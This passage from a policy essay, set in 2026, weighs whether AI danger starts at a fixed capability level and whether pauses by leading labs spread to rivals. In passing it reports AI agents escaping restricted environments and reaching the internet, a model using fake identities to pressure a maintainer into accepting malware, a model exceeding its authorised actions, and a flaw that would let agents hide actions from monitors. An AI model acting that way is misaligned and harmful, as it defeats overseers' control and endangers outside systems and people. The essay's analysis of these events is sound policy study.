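However, the prediction is hard to disprove. If terrorists used a closed model, people would probably conclude afterwards that its safeguards had been poor. The prediction would be more informative if the researchers said before any attack which developers they think have strong safeguards.

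Casper's forecast about hacking is easier to check. He said that open models reliably stay about six months behind the frontier, so one with the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol might appear "by around Christmas". He expects a period of disruption that may not last, which suggests that defenders can eventually catch up.

### Biology, hacking and loss of control

Biological weapons best fit the view that danger begins at a fixed level of capability, because defenders cannot patch the human body as they can software. Leading developers would still probably be the first to reach that level with general models, but a small laboratory might build a specialised biological model.

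The level of capability at which models become dangerous is very uncertain. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a December 2025 RAND study that found the models of the time could guide users through technical processes involved in developing biological weapons. Open-weight models have since overtaken some of the closed models of 2025 on general tests. If knowledge were the only obstacle, many people could already make such a weapon, yet Casper says there have been no major incidents so far. Perhaps the models' advice isn't good enough, or laboratory skill and materials are still the main obstacles, or very few people want to try.

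Safely designed trials could help settle this. Researchers could give novices the same model each year and measure how much it helped them with harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. They could then test whether defenders with much better models could detect and treat a simulated outbreak in time. If the old model stayed just as useful to novices and the defenders' better models made little difference, the danger would lie at a fixed level of capability.

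In hacking, the danger depends more on whether attackers move faster than defenders, but some targets respond much faster than others. OhmyNews' *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI* describes a Google report from November 2026 on two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, a security company used a language model to write a working attack. Another security company says that four days after the disclosure, an attacker had used a language model to write an attack and list targets, and was going after hundreds of organisations. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says that attackers still mostly use known flaws that nobody has fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. He wants defenders to use agents as well. Google sells such a service, but the PaperCut case supports his point fairly well.

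A business that installs fixes within hours is mainly at risk from attackers who can find new, undisclosed flaws, which takes the best models. A hospital that takes a year to install them is vulnerable to anyone whose model can exploit known flaws. Each year, researchers could test the same old open-weight model against realistic copies of the systems that banks and hospitals were using at the time. If its success rate fell steadily, defenders would be getting better at stopping older models. If the rate stayed high for hospitals, that old level of capability would still be dangerous to them.

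The danger of losing control of AI agents could begin at a fixed level of capability or exist only at the frontier. Pilz and colleagues note that if models above some level of ability are uncontrollable, a leading developer that recognises this and refuses to deploy one only delays the problem, because more and more actors will become able to build one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like this. But if people can contain a misbehaving agent with good monitoring and better models of their own, only agents more capable than those defences can handle would be a serious threat.

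OpenAI's record shows that having the best models doesn't guarantee containment. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity that led it to the attack until 19 July. According to California's complaint, when another agent escaped on 20 September, OpenAI detected it within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened.

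Newer models may also behave better. In a test by AISI, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malware, and Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports that one unreleased Anthropic model stopped an attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation, although Anthropic said it needed more tests before drawing firm conclusions.

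If that improvement is real and continues, the most dangerous agents might eventually come from followers who had matched Mythos 5's abilities but not the later work on its behaviour. Researchers could test this by giving equally capable models from different developers the same opportunities to escape. If the models' behaviour varied widely, a developer's care would matter more than the level of capability. If every model above a certain level tried to escape, regardless of who trained it, each additional developer to reach that level would add to the danger.

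## What other builders do when the leaders hold back

A developer that stops short of a dangerous level of capability achieves little if others reach it. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as a reason for weakening its promise to pause. Leading companies still held back several times over the next few months, mostly because their own agents had misbehaved. Other builders could have followed their example or used the time to catch up.

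### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and it included a commitment to pause that applied regardless of what other developers did.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and made pausing depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to delay until its own are at least as good.

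That leaves out what may be the most likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic doesn't promise any delay then. "Highly capable" is also a high bar, since in the February version it meant roughly a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought appropriate. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover. Rivals can't rely on that as they could on a firm promise. But the old promise was weaker than it looked, since Anthropic had always been free to revise it.

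Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. If one developer paused and others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this hasn't happened yet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

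In a post explaining the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gives further reasons. Governments had begun to care more about competitiveness than safety. A single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. It had become hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials tend to finish only after more powerful models have appeared.

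The difficulty of testing is a poor reason to make pausing conditional on a lead, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has just as much reason to be careful when its rivals are close. The argument about rivals is better, but it depends on what they would do. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start.

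The earlier policy did influence other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California, New York and the European Union have started to require such frameworks. This is good evidence that rivals will copy a safety practice, but a company gives up far less by writing a framework than by stopping a training run.

### The letter and the pauses

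On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

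Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more AI developers believed a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. The government had already forced two of them to wait. The June order against Anthropic kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to delay its full release. This is the clearest case that year of a restriction spreading from one company to another.

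OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some work after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success at tasks) for two weeks. *Path to Astra* says the company's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

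On 12 September, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, the news agency ANI reported. In comments on 15 September, reported by ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

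OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some got out, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

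The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

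The pause seems to have been useful because OpenAI found and closed real escape routes, which it could do whatever its rivals did. Reuters also reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

### What the others released

Other developers released models throughout this period. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and the Chinese company Xiaomi had released MiMo-V2.6, another open-weight model, by 22 September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed training, but restricted access at first. Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4 also came out in 2026. OpenAI itself began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses.

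Developers plan and train models for months before releasing them, so the timing of competitors' releases doesn't show that they took advantage of the pauses. Xiaomi could hardly have decided to build MiMo-V2.6 in response to OpenAI's pause a few weeks earlier. AISI published its tests of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in July, so DeepSeek had released that model before OpenAI's first pause.

OpenAI and Anthropic had each just learned that their agents had broken into real systems, which gave each company its own reason to pause, so their pauses don't show that restraint spreads either. Google may have restricted Gemini 4 Argon because of what other companies did, or because of what its own tests found. Altman's promise to let evaluators in is better evidence of influence, because he explicitly matched an existing commitment, but letting evaluators in doesn't require a company to slow down.

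Benchmarks wouldn't reveal the effect of such short pauses. Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models differ by two months depending on the definition of catching up, which is much larger than an effect of 11 days.

Better evidence would come from plans that companies had recorded before a pause. If a rival had scheduled a training run for October and then postponed it, and its staff cited another company's pause as the reason in internal messages, that would show restraint spreading. It would show the opposite if the rival had moved the run forward or bought extra chips to take advantage of the pause. Embedded evaluators might see such records, and companies could let them publish a summary without revealing technical secrets.

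A long pause announced in advance would also be informative, especially if forecasters had already estimated what each rival would release over the next year. Researchers could compare those forecasts with the actual releases, but they would still have to check for other causes of any difference, such as new export controls or a frightening incident.

Researchers could test whether followers depend on the leaders' models by studying what happens when a leading company withholds one. If the followers that usually train on its models' answers slow down more than those that don't, distillation is probably important. GPT-6.1 Astra may provide a small test if OpenAI keeps it off the market long enough.

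### Washington and Beijing

President Trump opposed a slowdown. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes him rejecting "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. But on 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

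A few days earlier, Trump and Xi had agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release, and that they would alert each other directly to serious incidents (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

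The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, but VOA points out that no written statement included this. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. It isn't clear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. The presidents were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

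Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said after the meeting that both leaders wanted AI regulations. This is hard to reconcile with his opposition to anything that would control the technology. The United States had also tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips three days earlier. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent calls American companies' technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

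The incident channel could still be useful, though neither government has promised to slow down. MIRI's proposed route to a treaty includes secure channels between officials, and two governments that report accidents to each other may later find it easier to report training runs.

### Who is inside

| Measure | Inside | Outside | Binding? | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American export controls, June | Anthropic | Other developers, though officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Yes, for several weeks | Customers could see that the models were off |
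| Anthropic's scaling policy | Anthropic | Everyone else | No, Anthropic can revise it | Outside reviewers check some risk reports, but Anthropic judges its own lead |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees who signed | Their companies | No | It contains no promise to check |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | Everyone else | No, and it ended on 1 October | Mostly OpenAI's own account |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers | No | In part, since evaluators don't yet have full access |
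| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Mistral and the Chinese developers | No | It provides for outside auditors |
| US-China dialogue | The two governments | Other governments | No | It sets no limit to check |

The Accord covers the most companies. Its signatories include all five that Epoch AI placed within a factor of ten of Grok 3's training compute in June 2025, and six of the 12 organisations that had trained a model with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. The six non-signatories in that group were Inflection, Mistral, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai and Aramco.

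This is good coverage of the largest training runs, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi haven't signed either, so the Accord leaves out the Chinese companies behind most of the strongest open-weight models. It also doesn't limit how fast its members can improve their models, so the six companies could follow every part of it and continue racing.

The measures that slowed development or kept models off the market, such as OpenAI's pauses and the export controls, applied to only one or two companies and ended within weeks. They are weak evidence of how other builders would respond if all five leading American developers agreed to slow down for a year.

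### How much time a pause buys

Predictions about such an agreement conflict. Anthropic's argument for its new policy suggests that less careful rivals would take the lead, along with the customers and money that come with it. ChinaTalk's argument about Chinese companies suggests that rivals would slow down too, because they would have fewer new models to learn from.

Suppose the leaders stop just before reaching a dangerous capability, and the nearest builder that carries on is *L* months behind. If that builder works at a fraction *r* of its usual speed, it reaches the capability after *L*/*r* months. A pause of *P* months therefore delays the capability's first appearance by *P* or *L*/*r* months, whichever is shorter.

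The table shows the delay from a 12-month pause. The nine-month lag is ChinaTalk's estimate. The 24-month lag comes from MIRI's figure of a "couple of years" for the country closest behind the United States and China. The one-month lag and the half speed are invented.

| Who pauses | Who carries on | Lag | Delay if they keep their usual speed | Delay at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | 1 month | 1 month | 2 months |
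| All American companies | Chinese companies | 9 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| All American and Chinese companies | Builders in other countries | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |

If one company pauses alone, it loses its lead almost immediately, which supports Anthropic's argument. If all the American companies pause and the Chinese companies keep their usual speed, the world gains nine months, but the Chinese companies are three months ahead when the Americans resume. If the Chinese companies slowed to half speed, they would still be three months short of the dangerous capability when the Americans resumed, and the Americans would keep their lead.

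Which of these happens depends partly on what the leaders stop doing. If they stop training but keep selling their best models, there is little reason to expect followers to slow down, because they can learn from those models until they have almost caught up. OpenAI's September pause was of this kind, because it covered training and internal use. Withholding the newest models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, is more likely to slow followers down. A company could even keep training in secret, which would protect its lead but defeat the purpose of the pause if the danger came from agents inside the company.

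The table also assumes that followers can't steal the leaders' unreleased models. If a rival stole the weights on the first day of the pause, its lag would fall to zero, and the leaders would gain no time. A long pause would therefore need good security from the start.
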